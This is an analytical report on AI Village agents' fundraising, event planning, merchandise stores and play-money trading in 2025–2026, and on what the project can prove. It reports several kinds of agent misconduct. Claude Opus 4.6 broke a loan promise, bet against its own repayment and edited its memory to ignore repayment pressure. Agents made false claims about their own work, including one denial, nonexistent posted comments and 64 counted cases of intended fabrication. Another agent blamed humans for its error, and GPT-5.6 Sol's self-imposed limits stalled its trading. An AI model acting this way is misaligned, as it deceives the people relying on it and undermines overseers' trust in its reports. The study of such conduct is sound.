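After the reading, a viewer suggested that the agents order food, and the agents decided to get some for Schiavo as thanks. She asked for cheese pizza because it was easy to find and order. The agents then went from one delivery website to another, trying to buy a pizza without a credit card.

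While they were still trying, a man from a running group walked over and offered the audience some cheese pizzas left over from the group's picnic. The runners had been sitting out of earshot and had nothing to do with the event. There were three pizzas according to Schiavo and the recap, but two according to an attendee called imago, who wrote in the chat that evening.

imago also confirmed to Claude Opus 4 that the agents had ordered nothing and that nobody in the audience had gone out for pizza. Without that message, the chat record would have looked very much like a successful purchase, since the agents discussed ordering cheese pizza and cheese pizza arrived within minutes.

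### Finding a human buyer

The agents had decided to hold a picnic on 29 June, so their follow-up survey asked which flavours of cake people liked. AI Digest reports that it received 13 responses. Schiavo didn't want to trust Claude with her credit card, so she offered to buy the cake, plates and cutlery herself. She also offered $100 for other supplies, and Eleos offered $250. The agents were to send Schiavo a shopping list by the Friday before the picnic.

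Under this arrangement, the agents would decide what to buy and a person would pay for it. Schiavo could also correct a bad order, and she expected she might have to refuse something absurd or bring napkins the agents had forgotten. AI Digest's recap mentions the picnic but does not record what anyone spent on it.

An agent can buy things this way only if somebody agrees to help. In August 2025 Binksmith told the agents about a planned "human use" capability, which would let them request help from people but would not guarantee an answer, according to AI Digest. In February 2026 the agents asked for human helpers at two parks they wanted cleaned, and nobody responded, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* Thirteen volunteers signed up through other routes, including one who had liked an article about why parks get dirty. Later that year, an agent's requests for people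 to test its puzzle game went unanswered for weeks, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.5*.

For the second San Francisco event, the organisers removed this uncertainty by assigning Schiavo to help from the first day.

### A hall in one afternoon

On Monday 8 June 2026, Tekofsky told the agents in the stronger models' room to organise an event. The agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. They agreed on a showcase of the Village's projects, with games and demonstrations.

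Schiavo offered the agents two venues: The Fold, which holds about 150 people, and Vivarium, which holds about 300. They unanimously chose The Fold. Schiavo signed the rental agreement, and by mid-afternoon the venue was "paid for" and booked for Saturday evening, according to AI Digest's model-written account. The previous team had spent nearly four weeks on this task without booking anything.

The newer models were much more capable, but the task was also much easier. Schiavo had already done what the agents had failed to do in 2025, which was to find places that were suitable, available and willing to deal with them. The agents only had to choose between two places, neither of which required them to phone anyone, prove nonprofit status or produce a card. The comparison therefore can't show how well the newer agents would have searched for places themselves.

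AI Digest's account doesn't identify who paid for the hall or how much it cost, and it gives no totals for food or printing. It does list a repository of planning documents that includes a budget, so the agents probably worked with some figures this time, though a budget wouldn't show what anyone spent.

Schiavo made the other purchases later in the week, going to Costco and FedEx on Thursday and doing more shopping on Friday. When her home printer broke, she had the printing done at FedEx. The cake came from Timeless Bakery. The account doesn't make clear who ordered it or whether she used her own money for any of this.

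The agents prepared much of what she needed. GPT-5.5 wrote food plans, drafted emails to the venue, made the print files and kept a to-do list for her. The agents' documents overlapped, and she had to ask for fewer before they reduced them to a single set of operating instructions. She also persuaded them to drop their rule against putting QR codes on printed material.

### Errors caught before printing

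Mistakes in paid printing are more expensive because somebody has to buy the corrected version. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed on the first day that the venue was on 26th Street, not 29th Street, before the wrong address had spread to all the flyers. During the park clean-up in February, the agents had sent volunteers instructions with the address of a park three miles away, and another agent found the mistake only on the fourth day of the five-day project.

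Claude Fable 5 joined the Village on the Tuesday of the event week and reviewed the materials as "Sam", a shy guest who would not ask for help. It found signs with outdated times and an activity that left guests stuck if the technology failed. It also found a poster of QR codes whose images disappeared when software converted it to a PDF, according to AI Digest. GPT-5.5 checked the QR codes by decoding them, and they worked when Schiavo tested them at the venue on Friday. The 2025 team had sent her a broken code, and one of o3's posters was a solid block of yellow.

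Claude Fable 5 also went into FedEx's online checkout to find out what the print order would cost. This is the clearest record of an agent pricing something for the second event. AI Digest doesn't report the price or say that Fable placed the order, and it is unclear whether Schiavo later bought exactly what Fable had priced.

One error went uncorrected, and the cake read "AI Village Feild Day". Claude Opus 4.8 blamed the humans for the misspelling when Schiavo showed the cake to the audience.

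### Fifteen guests

More than 70 people signed up for the event and 15 came, about a tenth of the hall's capacity. The 2025 event, held in a free park, drew more people even though the agents were weaker and the sign-up forms were broken.

Two events are too few to show why. The second had less than a week of publicity, and the first may have benefited from being a novelty. But choosing the hall committed somebody to a cost before the agents had any evidence of demand. Only 37 people had signed up by the next day, after AI Digest sent its newsletter. The event was five days away, though, so the agents might have lost the venue if they had waited.

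The low turnout could also have led to waste, since food for 70 people would have been more than four times what 15 guests needed. AI Digest doesn't report how much Schiavo bought, so it is unclear whether she expected so few guests.

Claude Fable 5 missed the evening because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US export-control directive. The other agents attended by video and text but had trouble seeing what was in the room. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, and Claude Opus 4.8 as a blank white rectangle. Nobody could have relied on agents with this difficulty to check a delivery for missing or damaged items.

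### Who carried out each step of a purchase

In both years, the agents took part in the first two steps of a purchase, deciding what to buy and finding out the price. The later steps are agreeing to the seller's terms, paying, and collecting the goods.

| Step | 2025 event | 2026 event |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Agents searched for a venue; Binksmith told them to use a park and o3 chose which one | Agents chose between two halls that Schiavo had found, and planned the food and printing |
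| Pricing | o3 found rooms for $460 to $920; Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned of the $7,500 price | Claude Fable 5 priced the printing; no record of an agent pricing the hall |
| Contracting | Nobody hired a venue | Schiavo signed the rental agreement |
| Paying | Agents tried to order pizza and failed | Somebody paid for the hall, but AI Digest doesn't say who |
| Collecting | Nothing to collect; a runner brought the free pizzas | Schiavo did the shopping and went to FedEx |

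No account of either event records an agent completing a payment. The evidence that no agent paid in 2025 is strong, because Binksmith denied that the card existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no funds and an attendee confirmed that the agents had not ordered the pizzas. The evidence for 2026 is weaker, because it is mainly the lack of any mention of a payment. AI Digest's account describes Schiavo running the errands and never mentions an agent with a card, but it contains no receipts.

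The agents could use a shop's website up to payment. During the event in the park, they tried several delivery sites. Later, o3 tried to buy from its own merchandise store and failed at payment. A year after the park event, Claude Fable 5 got a price from FedEx's checkout. These cases don't show whether an agent with a working card would have bought the right thing, at a sensible price and only once.

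After the first event, Schiavo suggested giving Claude a prepaid card "just to see what happens". The card would have limited the loss if an agent again imagined that its budget was larger than it was. There is no record that anyone tried this at the second event.

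## One agent's merchandise store, July to November 2026

The Village usually gets a new goal every Monday, as Binksmith explains. On 6 July 2026 the organisers instead gave each of 22 agents its own goal to pursue until 6 November. Claude Fable 5, which had tested signs and handouts for the second San Francisco event in June, had to make as much profit as it could from its own merchandise store. In four months it received about 20 orders and made roughly $360, according to AI Digest.

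### The fox store

AI Digest reports that Fable opened a shop on Fourthwall and made its first sale within ninety minutes. Getting the shop online hardly delayed Fable, though the same step had held up the agents of 2025 for days.

The shop's emblem was a fox curled into the shape of a comma, "a pause, not a stop". Fable had designed the fox as its profile picture on its first day in the Village, four weeks before it had anything to sell. Fable then built a second website with a free fable for each design. Readers could email requests, which Fable usually fulfilled within hours. By autumn it had around 50 products and 80 fables. The shop received only about 20 orders, so many of the products probably never sold.

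"Quiet days between orders are why I keep writing the story pages," Fable said. Free stories can be good advertising for a small shop because they give people a reason to visit and perhaps to care about a cartoon fox. But there are no published visitor numbers for either site, so nobody outside the project can tell how many readers became customers.

Fable's sales figures are less certain than those from 2025, which Binksmith took from the agents' accounts. Fable's are round numbers in a profile written by another model, and a similar summary had got the 2025 order counts wrong. Fable was generally careful about checking its work, but it could still be wrong about what it had done. It once denied posting in another chat until its browser history proved that it had.

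### Comparison with the 2025 winner

| | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 20 days | four months |
| Hours the Village ran | 31 | about 700 |
| Service | Printful | Fourthwall |
| Orders | 24 | about 20 |
| Profit | $126 | about $360 |
| Profit per order | $5.25 | about $18 |
| Orders per week | 8.4 | about 1.1 |
| Profit per week | $44 | about $20 |
| Profit per running hour | $4.06 | about $0.50 |
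| Group chat | open to viewers at first | agents only |

Fable earned more than three times as much per order as the 2025 winner but sold about a seventh as often, so its weekly profit was less than half as large. The gap in hourly profit was wider because the Village ran for much longer each day in 2026.

The high profit per order is hard to explain without knowing Fable's prices or revenue. Another agent's first sale on Fourthwall, a $15.58 sticker, made a profit of $4.81. At that margin, an $18 profit would require an order of about $58. Fable may have charged a larger markup, its customers may have bought several things at once, or one or two unusually large orders may have raised the average.

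Comparing weekly figures favours the 2025 winner for a reason unrelated to selling skill. The three-week contest mostly covered the period when a shop is new, while Fable's four-month average includes the long stretch after the first interested people had bought something. Comparing Fable's first three weeks with the whole 2025 contest would be fairer, but that requires the dates of Fable's orders.

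The 2025 contest also gave viewers four competing stores to follow, and some viewers had joked with the agents in the chat before buying. Fable was not competing in a formal contest, but another agent was selling merchandise too. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran a Fourthwall store and made about $32 from five orders, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Its first sale, the sticker, came on 8 July.

Neither store made nearly enough to cover the cost of running its agent. At the running costs the organisers reported in June, an average agent's share over four months would be about $2,500, or seven times Fable's profit. The actual cost was probably higher, since that estimate assumes four hours a day.

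### Few ways to reach a buyer

Fable was a far more capable agent than Claude Opus 4, but most of its advantages applied only after a customer had found the shop. The organisers' rule against unsolicited outreach was still in force, so agents could not freely repeat Claude Opus 4's Telegraph campaign on a site meant for humans.

Other agents had similar trouble during these months. GPT-5.4, whose goal was to get its art hung in people's homes, had emails held in quarantine and waited weeks for answers to its requests for human helpers, as AI Digest's *GPT-5.4* describes. It also failed to join Pinterest because the site required a date of birth and it would not invent one. In late October, DeepSeek-V3.2 asked twice to write to strangers, and an organiser denied both requests, calling the messages "unwelcome".

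Fable could take requests by email under the rule, which exempted replies. Most of its orders came from people it had exchanged messages with by name. This made customers loyal but limited how quickly the business could grow, because each new buyer had to find the fox, write to its maker and then decide to buy.

Agents could still find an audience under the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 ended the period with more than 2,000 subscribers to its Substack newsletter, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*. The organisers also approved about a dozen nearly identical messages from Gemini 3.1 Pro to developers of retro games. Fable might therefore have reached more people with a newsletter or with carefully chosen requests for approval. But subscribing to a newsletter is free, so a large readership would not have guaranteed many sales.

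AI Village had attributed the weak charity drive in April to a smaller audience and the fading novelty of AI agents. Both could have reduced merchandise sales too. Fable's quick first sale suggests that somebody was already watching when the shop opened, but sales over the following months suggest that few people were. Some of the same people were involved with both stores. Nervli, a human observer who often worked with Fable, also helped Gemini 3.5 Flash design T-shirts, as did Minuteandone, who had tested the charity website.

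### The August audit

On 12 August Binksmith asked every agent to examine whether its work served its goal. Fable replied, "I've been optimizing for craft and goodwill, not conversion." In a shop, conversion means turning visitors into buyers.

Fable spent much of its time on work that could not directly earn the store money. It maintained the Village Hub, a directory of the agents' projects, and drew icons for newcomers. It relayed Nervli's messages to other agents, and together they published a study of whether image-generating models can draw polyhedra whose faces a person could count. Fable also trained a tiny language model on the Village's chat logs. It agreed to 83% of 81 requests from other agents.

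Fable's assessment was accurate, but Fable doesn't seem to have changed its priorities much. Its notes from 5 November still listed a fable a day, the Hub, Nervli's messages and a daily check on Claude 3 Opus, an older model that was stuck in long pauses. Fable had also drawn hundreds of small pictures for a book of poems by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Those two agents started the book on 28 October, more than ten weeks after the audit, so Fable must have drawn the pictures in the last days of its sales goal. The titles of its last few computer sessions were about poems, a goodnight note and tidying up files, not the store.

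It is doubtful that Fable would have sold much more if it had written fewer fables and more advertisements. Gemini 3.5 Flash put more effort into promotion and earned less than a tenth as much. It asked other agents to link to its shop from their websites, mention it on Twitter and feature it in YouTube videos, but nearly all of these requests went unanswered. The two stores were run by different models, so comparing them can't establish which strategy is better.

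Goodwill may have been Fable's best sales method, since most of its orders came from people it knew. But its favours for other agents couldn't lead directly to sales, because those agents had no money to spend in the shop. Some of those favours could have led human readers to the fox, but Fable doesn't appear to have measured whether they did.

### Play money and a broken promise

Two agents spent the same months trying to accumulate mana (Ṁ), the play money that users of the prediction market Manifold bet on future events. An agent with a Manifold account could hold, spend, borrow and lose mana, which none of the Village's charity pages had allowed.

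GPT-5.6 Sol first set up a public ledger with a receipt for every trade and placed strict limits on what it could bet. By August these rules had nearly stopped it from trading. Binksmith and Nervli pointed this out, and Sol placed 16 trades the same afternoon, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

On 4 November, after the US midterm elections, Sol reported an overnight gain of Ṁ87.76. Four minutes later it corrected this to a loss of Ṁ98. It had relied on a feed of payouts, which left out 20 losses totalling Ṁ186 because losing bets pay nothing. Sol found them by going through all 558 of its bets. The three agents that miscounted their orders in 2025 had also relied on incomplete information about their accounts, but an organiser had to correct them. Sol ended the goal with a realised trading profit of Ṁ1,515.47, which it insisted was separate from cash, gifts and unsettled bets.

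Claude Opus 4.6 had the same goal and fared much worse. It started with Ṁ500 and accepted a Ṁ5,000 loan from a stranger, relayed by Claude Opus 4.5. On 5 August it wrote, "I absolutely intend to repay." Two days later it refused to, and it also bet against its own repayment on a market other users were following, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by the viewer floomf2653, uses time-stamped recordings to reconstruct what happened in between. Opus had bet heavily on the tennis player Jannik Sinner, partly because it wrongly believed he had won two Grand Slam titles. On the morning of 6 August, it realised that the loan was due the next day and that its mana was tied up in bets. It considered selling them at a loss to repay the lender. That afternoon, someone broke into its Manifold account and sent away Ṁ1,765, using an access token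 that Opus had left in a file anyone could read. Opus later got the mana back.

GLM-5.2, an agent whose goal was to improve the wellbeing of AIs, then began warning the others about messages asking Opus to repay. At 3:24 pm it concluded that Opus faced a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Opus changed an instruction in its memory to ignore all spam into one to ignore all pressure about the loan. floomf2653 argues that this led Opus to see repayment as giving in to coercion rather than as the honest thing to do.

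The order of events supports that explanation, but Opus also gave a simpler one. It said that repaying Ṁ5,150 would "directly contradict my goal", even if somebody else supplied the mana. An agent told to maximise a balance has an obvious reason not to repay a debt unless forced to, and the bet against repayment gave Opus a second reason. GLM-5.2's warnings may have made the refusal easier to justify.

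The agents also misread why people sent some of the mana. AI Digest's model-written summary of the goal describes more than Ṁ5,000 in "spontaneous community donations" after the theft. As floomf2653 points out, Manifold charges Ṁ10 to send a message, and many of these payments, including the largest, Ṁ5,000, came with requests to repay the loan. Opus finished with Ṁ44.25 in cash and about 45 unsettled bets. In November it wrote a frank account of what it had done.

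Nobody lost dollars, but once Opus controlled the borrowed mana, the lender had to rely on Opus's promise. The Village's usual arrangements had prevented this risk.

In mid-October, a bounty of 1,500 credits paid out in what AI Digest calls DeepSeek-V3.2's first outside economic transaction. AI Digest doesn't give the credits a dollar value or make clear whether the agent earned the bounty or offered it, so the figure can't be added to the Village's earnings.

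### The posters that Gemini 3.5 Flash took down

Gemini 3.5 Flash based much of its merchandise on the other agents' projects. Claude Opus 5 was disproving hundreds of mathematical conjectures, and Gemini turned dozens of the results into posters with green computer-terminal lettering. Some of the posters mocked a named academic's thesis. On 8 October Binksmith ordered Gemini to remove those posters, calling them "rude and out of line", and Gemini did so within hours.

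Print-on-demand made the item easy to remove, but it had also let an agent put the insult on sale without a printer or shop owner seeing it first. It is unclear whether anyone bought one.

Gemini had been more careful with another agent's name. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* recounts that Terra rejected several versions of a T-shirt Gemini designed for Terra's YouTube channel, asking Gemini to remove the colour black and the word "official", among other changes. Terra was in the chat and could object before the shirt went on sale, whereas an organiser had to object for the academic, who was not in the chat.

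Gemini also gave its first customer's full name in a message about the sticker sale. Fable's notes, by contrast, include a rule that buyers' names must never be made public.

### After 6 November

The Village has had no goal about money since these ended. The agents spent a few days reflecting on their work, and on 11 November they started a census of AI agents around the world, according to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*. They had a farewell goal from 25 to 30 November. Their instruction for 1 to 11 December is "Maximize your own joy."

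By late November, AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* listed grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for exploring the Village's data and writing up the findings. The smallest grant is nearly three times what Fable's store earned in four months.

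## How much the Village's results can prove

Tekofsky calls the Village an "existence proof", meaning that one example is enough to show a behaviour is possible. One agent made up major donors, and another opened a shop and made a profit. But the organisers don't present the Village as a controlled experiment, and one example can't show how often agents do these things. One agent's failure to raise much money also doesn't show that a second attempt would have failed.

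### The case for one long public run

Developers mostly test AI models with benchmarks, which are large sets of tasks that a program can grade. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability, because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train a model on. Scores can also understate ability, because a capable agent may fail when it meets a CAPTCHA. The paper recommends adding "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent a few long, messy tasks in the real world and study its logs closely. It surveys ten such projects, including the Village. Tekofsky co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent endorsement.

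One of the organisers made a more modest case on LessWrong, where they said the team chose a single "canonical" run over many repeated experiments because it mainly wanted to show policymakers, journalists and AI developers what current agents could do. The organiser also hoped a natural setting would bring out behaviour that complements laboratory findings.

The Village has also run for much longer than similar projects. Shaastra, a science magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, compared its 435 days with 48 hours for Smallville, a simulated town of AI characters, and two weeks for a simulation called Emergence World. Some of the episodes involving money needed a long run. Claude Fable 5's store received about 20 orders in four months, so a one-week trial would have shown almost nothing.

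Kokotajlo hoped the Village would make progress visible, as pictures do for image generators such as Midjourney. Anyone can give the same prompt to successive versions of Midjourney and see the improvement. That comparison works because only the model changes, whereas much else changed between the Village's two charity drives.

### Objections on LessWrong

One commenter, who had often briefed policymakers on AI safety, thought existing work already demonstrated the Village's abilities. The commenter also doubted that policymakers would connect such harmless activities with AI risks, and preferred to show them frightening demonstrations. An organiser asked for examples of frontier models using computers together to pursue open-ended goals. The commenter offered two projects in the game Minecraft and an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment. The organiser replied that real-world tasks were more like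 office work, and that reports about one of the Minecraft projects had greatly exaggerated what its agents could do.

The organiser was right that the Village differs from a game, at least where money is concerned. A game could not have shown that Reddit would suspend a fundraiser's account or that a sympathetic volunteer would refuse to hand over her credit card. But the Village is less unusual now than in mid-2025, as the ten projects in Kapoor and colleagues' survey show.

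Other commenters thought the money could do more elsewhere. Kokotajlo had suggested that AI safety funders give the Village about $4 million a year, and he gave $100,000 himself. One commenter would rather have funded LessWrong or new tests of whether models behave as intended. Another wrote that $4 million, about 4% of what Kokotajlo assumed the field spent, was clearly too much. That commenter thought anyone who wanted public pressure for a slowdown should pay for advocacy directly. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't feel strongly about the figure, but that he expected to learn about as much from the Village over the next few years as from METR, a leading evaluator of AI models. He asked whether the critic would cut METR's funding too, and admitted that he might be biased because the Village was partly his idea.

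The Village's results can't settle that argument, because it depends on what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. The objection is also weaker against the actual project, which costs far less than $4 million.

Some commenters feared that measuring what agents can do would help AI companies make them more capable. Kokotajlo considered this the main way the Village could do harm, but he thought greater public awareness was worth the risk. One commenter worried mostly about tests that companies could easily repeat. Nobody can rerun the Village exactly, which makes it fairly safe by that standard but also means its results prove little.

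A commenter from Lighthaven, which the agents had approached about their first event, argued that people interested in AI safety kept helping the agents, so the agents' successes were weak evidence of how they would fare with strangers. Lighthaven had turned the agents down, largely because hosting them would have felt more "fake" than an event at an ordinary venue. The organiser mostly agreed with the commenter, but added that an agent shows a useful skill when it works out for itself that it should ask sympathetic people.

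This objection applies to much of the evidence from donations and sales. Schiavo worked on the welfare of AI systems, and many donors and customers seem to have been viewers. The sales therefore show that agents could sell to people who already liked them, which is much easier than selling to strangers.

Another commenter predicted that agents would behave worse if their goal was to make as much money as possible, because charity is an unusually kind goal. Results were mixed when agents had individual goals in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to repay its loan, but Claude Fable 5 spent much of its time on free stories and favours.

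### Comparing one run with another

The Village usually runs one copy of each model, with one memory, through each goal once. By contrast, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes a study with five parallel simulated worlds that differ only in the model behind the agents. If one world turns out differently, the model is an obvious possible cause, although single runs could also differ by chance. Kapoor and colleagues warn that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because the same agent's results may vary more from run to run than two agents' results differ from each other.

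The two charity drives are especially hard to compare because researchers can't tell from two totals how much each change between the drives mattered. AI Digest keeps a dated log of scaffolding changes, which can help researchers rule out some explanations but can't replace the missing comparison runs.

The numbers are also small. If each of the 43 donors had been equally likely to give in either drive, independently of the others, they would still have split at least as unevenly as 26 to 17 more than one time in five, so chance alone could explain the fall in the number of donors. Claude Opus 4's lead in the merchandise contest, with 24 orders to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's eight, is harder to explain by chance. On the same assumptions, a split at least that uneven would happen less than once in a hundred contests.

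But the buyers probably weren't independent, since one fan could place several orders. The contest also ranked stores by profit, and the gaps were small. At the average profit per order, a single viewer could have moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from last place to third with four more orders, or given Claude 3.7 Sonnet the win with seven more.

Outside researchers could check some of this. AI Digest's dataset contains about 1.14 million computer actions with screenshots, so a researcher might be able to find Claude Fable 5's order page, count its sales and compare the total with the model-written summaries. Establishing how many customers were viewers would be harder, because the dataset leaves out viewers' accounts and researchers must agree not to try to identify anyone.

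The totals are also a poor guide to the most that agents could earn. Kapoor and colleagues value open-world evaluations partly because researchers can remove incidental obstacles to find out what an agent can do at its best. The Village's organisers instead added some obstacles, such as the outreach rule, though for good reasons.

The evidence for some of the agents' failures is stronger than the evidence for their earnings, because researchers have seen similar failures elsewhere. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which agents heard persuasive but false claims in a group discussion and later adopted them as memories, much as the Village's agents did with o3's imaginary mailing list. In Kapoor and colleagues' first evaluation, an agent published a simple app in Apple's App Store but made up a phone number for the review form. These cases suggest that fabrication and the spread of false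 beliefs are not unique to the Village.

### The "setup-only" label

Kapoor and colleagues' survey classifies each project by what humans did. It labels the human role in the Village "setup-only", as it does for an experiment in which agents built a web browser. It labels other projects "monitoring", "collaborative" or "mixed". Taken literally, "setup-only" means that people prepared the environment and then left the agents alone, which doesn't describe the money episodes well.

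| Episode | Human involvement after the start | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| Charity drive, 2025 | Viewers gave advice and technical help in the chat | Collaborative |
| Merchandise contest, 2025 | Viewers solved CAPTCHAs; organisers later diagnosed Gemini 2.5 Pro's misclicks | Mixed |
| First event, 2025 | Binksmith ended the venue search; Schiavo hosted | Collaborative |
| Charity drive, 2026 | Organisers reviewed outreach and corrected the agents' target; a supporter tested their work | Monitoring |
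| Second event, 2026 | Schiavo found the halls, signed the agreement and did the shopping | Collaborative |
| Claude Fable 5's store, 2026 | Binksmith prompted a review of its work | Monitoring |

The survey covers projects up to March 2026, so the label can only describe the first three of these episodes, which fit it worst. Tekofsky's own review of 2025 attributes the first charity drive and the first event to agents working "with active human participation in chat".

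The label makes more sense for the Village as a whole. After the organisers closed the chat in 2025, the agents worked without viewers' advice for most of the rest of the year, and Binksmith reports that the organisers send only a few messages a week. But a few messages can matter a great deal. One from Binksmith ended almost four weeks of searching for a venue. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers record when, why and how people step in. The Village's public chat contains much of this information, but nobody has published a full list of interventions for any of the money goals.

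The survey describes a useful comparison, Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with humans "monitoring". The first version, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost a substantial amount of money through poor planning, hallucination and excessive discounts. A later version made a weekly profit, although journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* still talked it into giving stock away.

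Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a $68 profit in the Village's merchandise contest, which also took place in the summer of 2025. Print-on-demand left it little chance of losing money, so the profit doesn't show that it was a better shopkeeper there than in Project Vend. Project Vend was a harder test of an agent's business judgement.

### What the results cost

Kapoor and colleagues put the Village's cost at about $50,000 a year. This is close to the organisers' estimate from spring 2025, which comes to about $44,000 a year for models and computers. By June 2026, a month after the paper appeared, Binksmith put the cost at $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year. None of these figures includes staff, and the Village has since doubled its daily hours.

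The table below compares what the agents brought in with a rough estimate of what it cost to run them. For 2026, it covers only the four main fundraisers and the two shopkeepers, and assumes each accounted for an average share of the June bill. The merchandise figures are profits.

| Episode | Brought in | Estimated running cost | Cost per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity drive, 2025 | $1,984 | $4,700 | $2.40 |
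| Merchandise contest, 2025 | $255 | $2,500 | $9.80 |
| Charity drive, 2026 | $510 | $1,900 | $3.70 |
| Two stores, 2026 | $392 | $5,000 | $12.80 |
| Total | $3,141 | $14,100 | $4.50 |

The agents cost more than they brought in every time, even without counting the organisers' work. Kokotajlo's single gift to the Village was about 32 times as large as everything in the table combined. The loss shows how far these agents were from supporting themselves, but it doesn't make the experiment a failure, because the organisers were paying to learn about agents. In a fictional scenario that accompanied his pitch, Kokotajlo imagined that by early 2026 the agents would be attracting six-figure annual donations to pay for their own computing. The real agents never had that goal, and their fundraising that spring gave little sign that they could have met it.

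### What AI Digest and the agents have measured

AI Digest has counted how often agents ask one another to do things, and how often the agent asked agrees and follows through. Its profiles include these figures for requests made to four of the agents.

| Agent receiving requests | Joined | Requests | Agreed | Followed through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | – | 96% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 40 | 97% | 83% |
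| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 81 | 83% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 10 | 90% | 80% |

Claude Fable 5 turned down more requests than the two older agents but did nearly everything it agreed to. GPT-4.1 agreed to almost everything and failed to deliver about a fifth of the time. An agent that refuses a request is often more useful to a team than one that agrees and doesn't deliver, because a refusal lets the others make a different plan. Other agents agreed to 91% of Claude Fable 5's own 127 requests and carried out 89%, according to AI Digest.

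These rates cover each agent's whole stay, so they don't measure coordination on the money goals. They also don't show whether a request was worth carrying out. For example, all four agents in the 2025 event team worked hard to recover o3's mailing list, which would have looked like excellent follow-through. Requests were also rare, with Claude Fable 5 making about one every six hours and receiving about one every ten.

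Tekofsky reports a more direct test of teamwork, in which the organisers had single agents attempt some of the Village's goals. A single agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. She doesn't give figures or name the goals, so the result may not apply to fundraising, but it fits the first charity drive, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work.

She also reports that the team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. The count leaves out false statements that an agent made without expressing that intention, such as any that came from misreading an order page. These may be much more common.

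In 2026 one of the agents, Claude Fable 5.1, had the goal of writing a widely cited paper on AI safety. It was a newer model than the one that ran the fox store. It published "Norms, Tools, and the Say/Do Gap", a 45-page study of 17 months of the Village's logs, on the research archive Zenodo. According to AI Digest, the paper checked what agents said they had done against records of the commands they had run.

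Claude Fable 5.1 and another agent, Kimi K3, rated the claims without seeing each other's answers. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of claims they agreed on and pₑ is the share they would be expected to agree on by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Their kappa was about 0.78. If they would have agreed on half the claims by chance, they actually agreed on 89%. They found no claim that the logs contradicted.

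This result is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the agents had stopped making false claims. A high kappa means the two raters agreed, but two AI models could miss the same errors. There could also be contradictions outside the sample. If the raters had found none in 100 randomly chosen claims, for example, the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as 3%. AI Digest reports that in September 2026, while Claude Fable 5.1 was working on the paper, another agent discovered that seven comments DeepSeek-V3.2 said it had posted did not exist.

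The paper's findings about instructions may be more useful to anyone running such a team. Claude Fable 5.1 found that 1,574 automated reminders in the chat had no lasting effect on the agents' behaviour, but a single change to their standing instructions raised their use of a particular kind of comment from 0% to 78% in three days. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a reminder of the outreach rule during the second charity drive, which fits this pattern.
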